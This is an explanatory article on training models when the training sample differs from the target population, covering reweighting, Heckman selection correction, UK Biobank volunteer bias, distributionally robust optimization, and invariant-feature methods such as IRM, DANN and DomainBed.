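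The method works without calibrated probabilities, but every outcome must occur in the source data and the model must be able to tell the outcomes apart. When s and f are close, small errors in the flagged share become large errors in r. With the crude age rule, if a survey put the town's share of over-50s at 51% instead of 50%, the estimate would rise from 6% to 8.8%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the main alternative, which estimates the frequencies by maximum likelihood. It uses the model's predicted probabilities as if they were the true ones, so it depends on them more than the confusion-matrix method does.

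In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, Lipton and colleagues estimated the new frequencies accurately and improved predictions. But they had created the shifts by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that label shift held. They acknowledge that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds if an unrecorded variable affects both inputs and outcome. They suggest correcting a model only after a test has detected a shift, and checking whether the source inputs, weighted by outcome, resemble the target inputs. With age as the only input, that check could not have distinguished the two towns.

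### Selection on something nobody recorded

Economists met a harder version of the problem in studies of wages, which are observed only for people who have jobs. Women who could earn unusually high wages for their age and education may be more likely to take a job, so even a perfect adjustment for age and education leaves a biased sample. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, modeled selection explicitly and applied the method to women's labor supply. The model has two equations:

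outcome: y = xβ + ε

selection: the data include y only if zγ + u > 0

Here x and z are recorded variables, β and γ are coefficients, and ε and u stand for everything unrecorded. If ε and u follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, u has variance 1, and ε has standard deviation σ, the average outcome among the people observed is

xβ + ρσ × φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The extra term is the selection bias, and Heckman treats it like a variable missing from the regression. The analyst first estimates each person's chance of selection, computes φ/Φ from it, and then adds this quantity to the outcome regression as another input.

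Suppose unexplained wages have a standard deviation of $5 an hour and ρ is 0.5. The observed average wage is then about $2 too high among women with a 50% chance of working, but only about 12 cents too high among women with a 98% chance. If ρ is zero, the bias disappears, and the lecture notes *The Heckman Sample Selection Model* point out that ordinary regression is then safe.

Weights based on recorded inputs cannot remove this kind of bias. Heckman's correction can, but only if its assumptions are right. It needs z for people both inside and outside the sample, and it assumes the bias has the shape implied by a normal distribution. In practice it also needs a variable that affects selection but does not directly affect the outcome. Without one, φ/Φ is often so close to a linear function of the other inputs that the regression can barely separate the two. A variable that affects only selection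 is hard to find in hospital records, because almost anything that brings a patient in for testing may also be related to the illness.

### Volunteers in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is the largest practical test of reweighting. The study invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared 491,268 participants with 687,491 census records of people from the same age groups and areas. The census had a 95% response rate. Among the volunteers, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census, even though the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average.

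All 21 associations between variables that van Alten and colleagues examined were also biased, and a few had the wrong sign. For example, older volunteers were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, but in the census older people were more likely to. To build weights, the team predicted participation from variables such as sex, year of birth, education, employment, housing and region. Including interactions, there were 4,820 candidate predictors. Weighting raised the estimated share of people reporting poor health to 8.5%. It removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables and 78% in the others.

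The 87% figure somewhat overstates the correction, because the same variables were used to build the weights and to test them. When van Alten and colleagues removed the two variables in each association from the weighting model, the correction fell to about 69%. That is still a large improvement, and probably a better guide to variables that the census does not record. Weighting reduced the effective sample size to an average of 156,698, or 32% of the original. The standard formula would have given 41%, which is too high here.

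Schoeler and colleagues weighted the same volunteers to match the Health Survey for England, using 14 variables. The effective sample size in their genetic analyses was similar, at about 36% of the actual size. Employment and overall health had a correlation of −0.25 in the reference survey but only −0.06 among the volunteers. They then used the weights to rerun searches for genetic variants linked to 19 traits. Of the 1,690 variants that reached the usual significance threshold, 25% had effects at least a fifth smaller after weighting and 17% had effects at least a fifth larger. They found no evidence that any effect changed direction. Effects on education, diet and smoking changed most, while effects on physical measures such as blood pressure changed less.

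The size and direction of the correction partly depend on the reference data. Only 64% to 68% of the people approached for the Health Survey responded, so it may also have volunteer bias. Earlier work that used the survey to weight UK Biobank found only small changes in how lifestyle relates to mortality. Van Alten and colleagues used census weights and also found mostly small changes, but the hazard ratio for death in people who did no physical activity, compared with the most active, rose from 1.34 to 2.03. In genetics, *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* reports larger effects and higher heritability after correction, whereas Schoeler and colleagues more often found reductions in both.

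These studies are good evidence for weighting when estimating averages and associations, but weaker evidence about prediction, because neither team trained a model to predict individual outcomes and tested it on the wider population. Schoeler and colleagues also call weighting second best to recruiting a random sample, because weighting cannot correct for reasons for volunteering that are unrelated to the recorded variables.

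### Samples that researchers bias on purpose

Case-control studies come closer to a test of prediction. Researchers who study a rare disease often recruit equal numbers of people with and without it, because a random sample would contain too few cases. A two-phase case-control study also oversamples people with a rare exposure, so selection depends on both an input (the exposure) and the outcome. The researchers know the selection rates, so weighting should be easiest in this setting.

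In *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies*, Krautenbacher, Theis and Fuchs (2017) simulated populations of 100,000 in which 10% of people had the exposure and 10% had the disease. They trained classifiers on samples in which half the people had the exposure and half had the disease, then measured AUROC on unbiased test data. Nearly every correction they tried improved logistic regression. For random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, most corrections made no difference or lowered AUROC when the inputs were continuous. A test on hepatitis data, with 2,000 training records drawn from a million, gave similar results.

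Most of the corrections copied underrepresented records or drew them more often. Krautenbacher and colleagues argue that repeating records makes people in a small group look more alike than they are. Only one correction consistently helped random forests. It fitted a normal distribution to the inputs in each group and drew artificial records from these distributions in the population's proportions. That should work well only if the inputs are roughly normal, although it also helped in simulations where they were not. The comparison may understate the value of correction, because AUROC does not measure whether a correction fixes the inflated risks that a model learns from a sample in which half the people are ill.

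### Missing overlap and exploding variance

Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that the source lacks entirely. If scheme A had sampled nobody under 50, their weight would have been 0.5 divided by zero. Van Alten and colleagues avoided one version of this problem by removing from the census data everyone who lived too far from an assessment center to receive an invitation. This made the weights valid but narrowed the target population to people near those centers.

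Partial overlap also causes problems. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) showed that weighting can fail even in simple cases, and proved guarantees for unbounded weights if their second moment, the average squared weight, is finite. When the weights average 1, the second moment is 1 plus their variance, the same quantity that divides n in the effective sample size. It can be infinite even when the populations look fairly similar. For example, it is infinite if an input follows a bell curve with the same center in both populations but a standard deviation 1.5 times as large in the target, because rare extreme cases in the source need enormous weights. The weighted error is still correct on average over many samples, but it may be far off in any one sample.

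The problem also grows with the number of inputs. If ten independent inputs each shifted as much as age did in scheme A, the effective sample size would be about 29 of the 2,500 records, or 1.2% (0.64 to the tenth power).

A common compromise is to weight partially, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the young in scheme A count twice as much as the old, instead of four times as much under full weighting. The estimated mean risk is 7.3%, between the unweighted 8.4% and the correct 6%, and the effective sample size is 90% of the actual sample size instead of 64%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things the analyst does not know, such as how misspecified the model is, and proposes averaging models trained at several powers.

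*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) handles large numbers of inputs by compressing them into a few features relevant to the outcome, then estimating weights from those features alone. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six synthetic and real datasets. The theory assumes that the compression loses nothing relevant to the outcome, which is hard to guarantee when outcomes are available only in the source data. A doubly robust estimator is another option. It combines weights with a model of the outcome and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) cites recent extensions of this approach to regression. All these methods reduce variance, but they still assume covariate shift, so they would not fix scheme B.

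### Do weights still matter in large neural networks?

Weights change a simple model because it cannot avoid making errors, and the weights determine which errors it makes. A large neural network can often fit every training example perfectly, so there may be no errors to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, and people usually train such a model for three or four.

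The usual training loss explains why. For an example that the network classifies correctly with a score of m, the loss is roughly e^(−m), and a weight of w changes it to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by 5.5. This matters when scores are around 5. But once a network fits all its training data, it can keep reducing the loss by making every score larger, and 5.5 is negligible next to a score of 500. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of how the weights' effect fades.

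The explanation also suggests remedies. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalize large scores, did not. Stopping training early also helps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two common and two rare classes of handwritten digits. Without weights, the network took about 183 steps to begin telling the rare classes apart, but with weights it improved on all four classes by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training reach the same solution and differ only in the order of learning. An analyst who uses either regularization or early stopping must still choose how much, and Byrd and Lipton object that neither has any obvious connection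 to the size of the shift.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attributed the problem to the loss instead of the size of the network. They replaced the usual loss with one that falls like 1/m when the score m is high. Giving an example a weight of w then has the same effect as dividing its score by w, which matters equally however large the scores are. In networks that fitted all their training data, the weighted new loss beat the weighted usual loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. However, their theory required weights equal to the cube of the ordinary importance weights, and larger-than-ordinary weights also worked better in their experiments. With such weights, the weighted training error no longer estimates the target error, so the original argument for weighting does not apply. Discarding examples from the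 overrepresented class also performed competitively.

The fading probably damages the first view less than it seems to. Logistic regression on a dozen clinical variables cannot fit every patient perfectly, so the sample weights keep their effect. Under pure covariate shift, weighting matters less anyway for a flexible model with enough data. Under label shift, an analyst can adjust the predicted odds after training, but must first recalibrate a network that has fitted its training data perfectly, using held-out data, because such a network tends to be overconfident. If it gives a probability of 99.99%, adjusting from 20% prevalence to 5% lowers this only to 99.95%. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a compromise in which the analyst keeps most of a trained network fixed and retrains only the last layer on weighted data. It focuses on cases where that layer has too few parameters to fit every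 example, so the sample weights still affect the result.

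## Second view: train for the worst plausible population

Reweighting requires knowing how the target population differs from the source. Often nobody knows, because the developer cannot foresee where others will use the model, or because people stayed out of the data for reasons that nobody recorded. Those who hold the second view therefore write down a set of populations that might turn out to be the target. They then train the model to do as well as possible on whichever population in the set is worst for it. This is distributionally robust optimization (DRO):

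minimize, over models, the largest average error in any population Q in the set

The two invented models that diagnose a disease show the appeal of this view. Model B was more accurate where a fifth of patients were 65 or over, but model A is more accurate wherever more than 56% are. If only the mix of ages can change, A's accuracy cannot fall below 66%, whereas B's could fall to 55%. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) proves more generally that when only the sizes of groups change, a model's average error changes by at most the gap in error between its best and worst groups, multiplied by the share of the population that shifts from some groups to others.

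### Choosing the set

The set can include every population within some distance of the training data. A common measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the variance of the importance weights that would turn the training data into the other population. The town of 10,000 people is at a distance of 0.28 from sample A, which had too many older people, and 0.06 from sample B, which had too many ill people. A set with a radius of 0.3 would therefore include the town in both cases. The analyst would not need to know whether the mix of ages or the relation between age and illness had changed.

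Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses known groups instead. Its set of plausible populations contains every possible mixture of the groups, and since the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, the method minimizes the highest group error. Training starts with equal weights on all groups. Each round raises the weights of groups with high errors, for example by multiplying each weight by e^(0.1 × error) and rescaling, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error. These weights can lose their effect in large networks, just as importance weights do, so Sagawa and colleagues recommended the same remedies, early stopping or a penalty on large parameters.

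Group DRO can produce very cautious predictions when a model is simple. The best single prediction for everybody in the town is 6%, but Group DRO with two age groups would give 10%, the risk among older people, because their outcomes are harder to predict. It would give 10% even if only one person in a hundred were over 50.

A set can also describe uncertainty about how people entered the data. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, estimated each person's chance of selection and trained for the worst case within a fixed margin of the estimates. They assumed that, among people with the same inputs, selection does not depend on the outcome. Their method therefore allows for errors in the weights but not for scheme B.

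### A bound on unexplained selection

Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022) dropped that assumption in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, which they revised in June 2026. Their method lets selection depend on the inputs in almost any way, and limits only how much it can depend on the outcome among people with the same inputs. The limit is a number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1:

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X) ≤ Γ

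Scheme A selected on age alone, so the ratio is always 1 and Γ = 1 is enough. Under scheme B, 40% of ill young people entered the sample, compared with 10.6% of all young people, a ratio of 3.8. Among people over 50, the rates were 40% and 13%, a ratio of 3.1. Γ must therefore be at least 3.8.

By Bayes' rule, the true risk of an outcome is the observed risk divided by this ratio. Among the young, dividing the observed 7.5% by 3.8 gives the true 2%, and among the old, dividing 30.8% by 3.1 gives 10%. But an analyst who knows only that Γ is 3.8, and not the ratio itself, can conclude only that the true risk is between 2% and 28% among the young and between 8% and 82% among the old.

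The worst population that Γ allows is the one in which, for each kind of person, the outcomes that the model predicts worst are as common as possible. If Γ = 2, the worst-predicted third of outcomes count double and the rest count half, which keeps the total weight at 1 (2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1). In general, the worst-predicted 1/(Γ + 1) of outcomes get a weight of Γ and the rest get 1/Γ.

Suppose that patients with the same inputs stay in hospital for 2, 3 or 10 days, equally often. Ordinary training with squared error predicts the mean, 5 days. The squared errors are then 9, 4 and 25, which average 12.7. In the worst case for Γ = 2, the 10-day stays count double and the average rises to 18.8. A prediction of 6 days has a slightly higher ordinary average, 13.7, but its worst-case average is 14.8, the lowest of any prediction.

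This calculation looks hard to build into training, because the worst outcomes change whenever the prediction changes. Sahoo and colleagues solved the problem with a result from finance about the average of the largest losses. They replaced the ordinary error L with

(1/Γ) × L + (1 − 1/Γ) × a + (Γ − 1/Γ) × max(L − a, 0)

where a is a cutoff that the computer learns along with the prediction. With Γ = 2, the formula becomes ½L + ½a + 1.5 × max(L − a, 0). An error below the cutoff counts half, and any part of an error above the cutoff counts double. The average of this new loss is lowest when a separates the worst third of errors from the rest, and it then equals the worst-case error. For the prediction of 6 days, that is 14.8 again.

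In practice, one neural network learns the prediction for each kind of person and a second learns the cutoff. If the first network is flexible enough, it can minimize the worst case separately for each kind of person. The same model is then best for every mix of inputs, as long as the training data cover the kinds of people in the target, so the analyst needs no information about the target's inputs. A simpler model, such as a straight line, still needs importance weights. Sahoo and colleagues proved that, when the relations are smooth, their method learns from data almost as fast as ordinary regression.

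### Why the bound applies to people with the same inputs

Most earlier work on DRO limited the overall difference between the two populations. For selection, such a bound compares each person's chance of entering the data with the average chance for everyone. Sahoo and colleagues argue that this usually requires a larger Γ, because it must also cover selection on recorded inputs. With an overall bound, Scheme A would need a Γ of 2.5 instead of 1. Scheme B is an exception and would need 3.4 instead of 3.8.

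Their more important argument is that an overall bound can guard against the wrong thing. In their example, outcomes are +10 or −10 for three quarters of people and +4 or −4 for the rest. In both groups, two thirds of the recorded outcomes are positive. Ordinary training predicts 3.3 for the larger group and 1.3 for the smaller one. Both predictions are too high if people with positive outcomes were more likely to enter the data. With Γ = 1.5, Sahoo and colleagues' method lowers both to zero.

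With an overall bound of 1.5, the prediction for the larger group falls to 1.0 while the prediction for the smaller group stays at 1.3, which reverses their order. The larger group has bigger errors, so the worst population under an overall bound contains more people from that group. Preparing for this change in group sizes has no benefit when the model has each person's group as an input and can predict for each group separately. The overall bound still protects a model that is too simple to make separate predictions.

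### Two tests on health data

Sahoo and colleagues first tested the method on the length of stay of 19,571 intensive care patients at a hospital in Boston. The model predicted the number of days, up to 10, from 20 facts recorded in the first 24 hours. The researchers created sampling bias by redrawing the training patients by length of stay, favoring common lengths in one version and rare ones in the other. They gave the methods no information about the redrawing. As Γ rose, error on the biased data went up and error on the original population went down. With an overall bound, error on the original population fell only modestly.

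The second test used real sampling bias. The training data came from the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, an online survey by the US Census Bureau with 1,121,213 responses and a response rate of 2–10%. Earlier research had found that models trained on this survey overestimate how common mental health problems are. The target data came from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey with 423,807 responses and a response rate of 44%. The models used 44 inputs, such as age, income and the unemployment rate in the person's state, to predict an anxiety and depression score from 0 to 12.

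With ordinary training, linear models, neural networks and ensembles of decision trees all had similar errors on the telephone survey, so flexibility alone did not help. As Γ rose, error on the online survey rose, while error on the telephone survey fell at first and then rose. Bounding selection among people with the same inputs gave lower error than an overall bound at every value of Γ tested. Importance weights for age, gender, education, income and race slightly improved the linear model but made little difference to the neural network, as the theory predicts.

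The telephone survey is an imperfect standard. More than half of the people contacted did not respond, and some people may describe their mental health differently to an interviewer than on a website. The survey also did not measure the score in 2021, so the researchers estimated it from another question, using a conversion based on 2018 data from three states and Guam. Part of the difference between the surveys may therefore come from measurement rather than selection.

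### Robust training can move predictions the wrong way

Γ limits how strong the bias can be but doesn't specify its direction. The measure of error determines which way the predictions move. For a yes-or-no outcome with squared error, the robust prediction is the plausible risk closest to 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. With Γ = 3.8, the plausible risks in sample B run from 2% to 28% for the young and from 8% to 82% for the old. The robust predictions for the town are therefore 28% for the young and 50% for the old, even further from the true 2% and 10% than the 7.5% and 30.8% from ordinary training.

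| Average squared error | Ordinary training | Robust training, Γ = 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True town | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Worst town that Γ allows | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Robust training does better in the worst town, as guaranteed. But the true town is far from the worst, because the sample had too many ill people rather than too few. An analyst who knew this could do better by considering only populations with less illness than the sample.

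In the mental health experiment, robust training may have moved predictions in the right direction by luck. For a predicted average score m and a true score y, the error measure was m − y × ln(m), which is the usual measure for counts (the Poisson log-likelihood with its sign reversed) without a term that depends only on y. Dropping that term does not affect ordinary training, but it can change which outcomes are worst. Without it, the lowest scores have the largest error whenever m is above 1, so robust training lowers the prediction. That was the right direction because the online survey exaggerated distress. It would also explain why error eventually rose, since a large enough Γ lowers predictions too far. With the term included, a score of 12 would have a larger error than a score of 0 when m is 3 (9.8 versus 3.0), and the predictions might have moved down less or even moved up.

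### How much caution is worth its cost

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) analyzed this tradeoff in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. They measure the difference between two populations by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far an analyst would have to move the data points of one to make it match the other. The set contains every population within a radius r of the training data. They proved that a model's excess error in the target, compared with the best possible model there, is at most

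K × (distance from the target to the nearest population in the set) + (a cost of caution) + (a remainder that does not depend on r)

where K limits how quickly the error can change as the data points move. For ordinary training, the first term is K times the full distance from source to target, and there is no cost of caution. As r grows, the first term shrinks until the set includes the target, but the cost of caution keeps growing. The best radius is therefore often somewhere in between, which fits the fall and rise in the mental health experiment, although that experiment used a different kind of set.

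Much of the earlier theory did not show this tradeoff because it bounded error in the source population or in the worst case, and those bounds only got worse as the radius grew. The new result is still an upper limit on error, so it does not prove that DRO beats ordinary training for a particular target, and in scheme B DRO would not.

Li and colleagues also found that the most useful method depends on what the analyst knows about the shift. DRO does better when the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction. When the analyst knows the direction but underestimates the size, an alternative called robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable level of error and makes the error grow as slowly as possible as the population moves away from the training data.

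Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of Γ a key limitation of their work, because an analyst cannot find the right value from the training data. They suggest two ways to estimate it roughly. With data from two hospitals, an analyst can see which values help a model trained at one hospital work at the other. With only inputs from the target population, the analyst can treat each input as if it were the outcome and measure how strongly selection seems to depend on it. The second method assumes that selection on the real outcome is about as strong as selection on the inputs. In sample B, age is the only input and its mix is nearly right, so this method gives a Γ of 1.1 when 3.8 is needed.

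Robustness to sampling bias can also conflict with robustness to faulty data. Sahoo and colleagues note that their method gives more weight to cases with very large errors, while methods for handling corrupted records give such cases less. If a stay of 10 days is a typing mistake, training for the worst case increases the mistake's influence on the model.

### Group DRO and simpler methods

Kim and colleagues tested Group DRO on tabular foundation models, networks that are pretrained on many tables and can predict on a new one without retraining. Each group combined a yes-or-no attribute with the outcome, so one group might be women with high incomes. On five standard datasets, a leading model called TabPFN-3 averaged 74% accuracy across the groups but only 48% in the worst group. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a much older method, reached 46% in the worst group, so pretraining had barely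 helped there.

The researchers then retrained part of TabPFN with Group DRO, using either the true groups or groups estimated by clustering the model's internal representations of people with the same outcome. They also tested the models on US census income data, both within a state and when applied to a different state. The table gives average accuracy in the worst group.

| | Five datasets | Income, same state | Income, different state |
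|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, no retraining | 47.9% | 66.8% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN, ordinary retraining | 48.0% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN, Group DRO with estimated groups | 72.6% | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| TabPFN, Group DRO with true groups | 73.7% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| New network, Group DRO with true groups | 71.8% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| TabICL, balanced examples, no retraining | 72.0% | 76.1% | 76.2% |

The simplest method, in the last row, gives another pretrained model, TabICL, a set of examples balanced across the true groups and changes nothing else. It came within two percentage points of the best Group DRO result in all three columns. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing versus DRO, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from knowing the groups and giving the small ones enough influence.

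Retraining a small part of the network near its output was also enough. Kim and colleagues got the 72.6% in the table by changing only 8,320 of TabPFN's 53 million parameters. Those 8,320 control how much weight the model gives each example when it makes a prediction. Retraining the whole model with Group DRO gave 69.0%. Retraining the same small part with the ordinary objective gave 47.3%, so the objective mattered much more than the number of parameters.

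The large gains partly reflect how the researchers defined the groups. Suppose 20% of people with certain inputs have high incomes. A model that correctly gives each of them a 20% chance will classify them all as low earners, so its accuracy for the high earners will be zero. Group DRO raises that accuracy by making the model predict the rarer outcome more often, which may make its probabilities less accurate. An analyst could get a similar effect by lowering the cutoff for predicting a high income, but the published comparisons do not include this. They do include ordinary retraining with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which raised worst-group accuracy by a surprisingly small 0.4 points, perhaps because the retraining was too gentle to change the model much.

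Estimated groups are less reliable than true ones. In Massachusetts, Group DRO with estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy on the income data from 77.0% to 70.9%, while Group DRO with true groups raised it to 79.3%. Kim and colleagues saw a similar failure when they moved a model from Massachusetts to Michigan, and suggest it may have happened because the clusters did not match the groups in the test.

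Training without groups worked even less well. When the researchers retrained the same small part of TabPFN for the worst population within a chi-squared distance, every radius they tried gave lower worst-group accuracy on the five datasets (37.1% to 47.2%) than ordinary retraining (47.3%). The cases with the largest errors may simply have been hard to predict, and giving them more weight does not necessarily help a group that the training data underrepresent.

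## Third view: rely only on relations that hold everywhere

Robust training prepares a model for many populations, but the model can still use any association in the training data. People who hold the third view think those associations are the problem. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. It could therefore miss a collapsed lung in a patient who had not yet been treated. An association that helps in the training data but may not hold elsewhere is called a spurious correlation.

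Causal relations should be more likely to hold in new populations. The things that make a lung collapse do so in any hospital, whereas the tube appears only where doctors have already treated the collapse. If a model's inputs are all the direct causes of the outcome Y, and the way they produce it stays the same, then P(Y | causes) is the same in every population, even if the causes become more or less common or the outcome has different consequences. This is the covariate shift assumption applied to a few chosen inputs instead of all of them.

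### A cause and an effect as predictors

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use an example with one cause and one effect. In a medical version, X₁ is a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y is the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ is a laboratory test that responds to the illness. All three are centered on zero:

X₁ = random variation with variance v

Y = X₁ + random variation with variance v

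X₂ = Y + measurement error with variance 1

Hospital A has v = 10 and hospital B has v = 20. The best prediction from exposure alone is Y = X₁ at both. The best prediction from exposure and the test is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ at A and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ at B, so the weights depend on the hospital. But adding the test reduces the average squared error at A from 10 to 0.9.

Suppose hospital C is like A, except that its laboratory equipment reads b units too high. The error of A's two-input model becomes 0.9 + 0.83b², while the error of the exposure-only model, which ignores the test, stays at 10. The two-input model's error is about 84 if b is 10, but 4.2 if b is 2. The exposure-only model has the lower error only if the equipment is off by more than 3.3 units, about 0.7 standard deviations of the test readings at A.

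The theory behind the third view involves the same tradeoff. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains that a causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error when the inputs can change by any amount but the mechanism producing the outcome cannot change. In this sense, the third view is an extreme form of the second, and it can be much too cautious when the real change is mild.

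### Searching for invariant relations

In practice, analysts don't know in advance which inputs are causes. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) presents a method for finding them by comparing several environments, such as hospitals, periods or experimental settings. For every subset of the inputs, the method fits a regression and tests whether the relation and the spread of its errors are the same in every environment. It discards the subsets that fail and reports only the inputs that appear in all the remaining ones. If the method's assumptions hold, the analyst can have a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, that all the reported inputs are true causes.

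The method often identifies few causes. In the example it would identify none, because even the correct model, the regression on exposure alone, fails the test: its errors have a variance of 10 at A and 20 at B. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added input, reaching about 34 million for 25 inputs. The method also suits images poorly, because a single pixel can hardly be called a cause of the outcome.

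Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to get around these limits. Instead of choosing among the inputs, a network learns a representation Φ, a set of features computed from them, on which the same final prediction rule w is best in every environment:

minimize Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must have the lowest possible error on Φ in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e and w∘Φ means applying w to the features. Solving this exactly is hard, because checking each Φ requires finding the best rule in every environment. The practical version lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies it by a number w, fixed at 1:

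minimize Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

If making every prediction slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the model receives a penalty. The analyst sets the size of the penalty by choosing λ.

For instance, ordinary training on equal amounts of data from A and B gives 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂. The best multiplier for these predictions is 0.985 at A and 1.008 at B, so both hospitals add to the penalty. Only two linear models have no penalty, the one that uses exposure alone and the one that predicts zero for everyone. Exposure alone has the lower error, so a large enough λ leads to the causal model. But the multipliers are so close to 1 that an analyst would need roughly 800 patients at A and 1,700 at B for the differences from 1 to reach two standard errors.

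Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%. They colored each digit red or green, and the color matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A model that used only color would average 85% in training and 10% in the test. Ordinary training did worse than chance on the test set, and IRM did better.

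Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that this success is fragile. In their linear model, IRM is sure to discard the misleading features only if there are more training environments than such features, so data from five hospitals would not be enough to rule out ten misleading features. Otherwise, a model that uses misleading features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training error than the correct model, in which case IRM selects it. For nonlinear models, they proved that a solution can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on a population that is different enough, which is the situation IRM is meant to handle.

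### Learning features that look alike

Another approach is to learn features whose distribution is the same in every population. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts. One computes features, another predicts the outcome from them, and a third predicts which population each case came from. Training adjusts the features to make the outcome predictions more accurate and the population predictions less accurate. The target cases don't need outcome labels, because the third part is trained only to predict their origin.

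The justification comes from an error bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, separately from their impossibility theorems. For any rule h in the family the learner can choose from,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + J

D measures how different the source and target inputs look. Two rules in the family may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and D is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. J is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. DANN is designed to make the source error and D small, and it assumes that J is small as well.

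Matching the features can make J large. Suppose half the patients are ill in both populations, and the network gives ill source patients the same features as healthy target patients, and healthy source patients the same features as ill target patients. The feature distributions match, so D is zero. A classifier that makes no errors on the source then gets every target patient wrong. J is 1, but nobody can measure it without target labels.

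Matching features also leads to errors without such a swap if prevalence differs. If 50% of source patients and 10% of target patients are ill, a model using matched features must flag the same share of patients in both groups. Its error rates on source and target patients must then add up to at least 40 percentage points. In the toxin example, matching would discourage the model from using exposure itself, because the variance of exposure differs between hospitals A and B.

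*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared several methods on images with spurious correlations and very few unlabeled target cases. Some of the methods did worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes this to DANN and similar methods often aligning irrelevant attributes, such as the background of a photograph, instead of the features that matter. Its own version of robust training did much better, which is some evidence for the second view.

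### DomainBed

Researchers had proposed dozens of these methods by 2020, but tested them on different data with different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed and trained 58,000 models with 14 methods on seven image collections. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time as the target and trained on the rest.

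Every method has settings, such as λ in IRM, and the best ones for the target are unknown without target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore chose settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain left out in turn, or by accuracy on the target itself. They included the third for comparison, although it is a form of cheating because it uses target labels. The table gives average target accuracy, and its last two rows show the colored digits separately.

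| | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a left-out domain | Chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Colored digits, ordinary training | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| Colored digits, IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |

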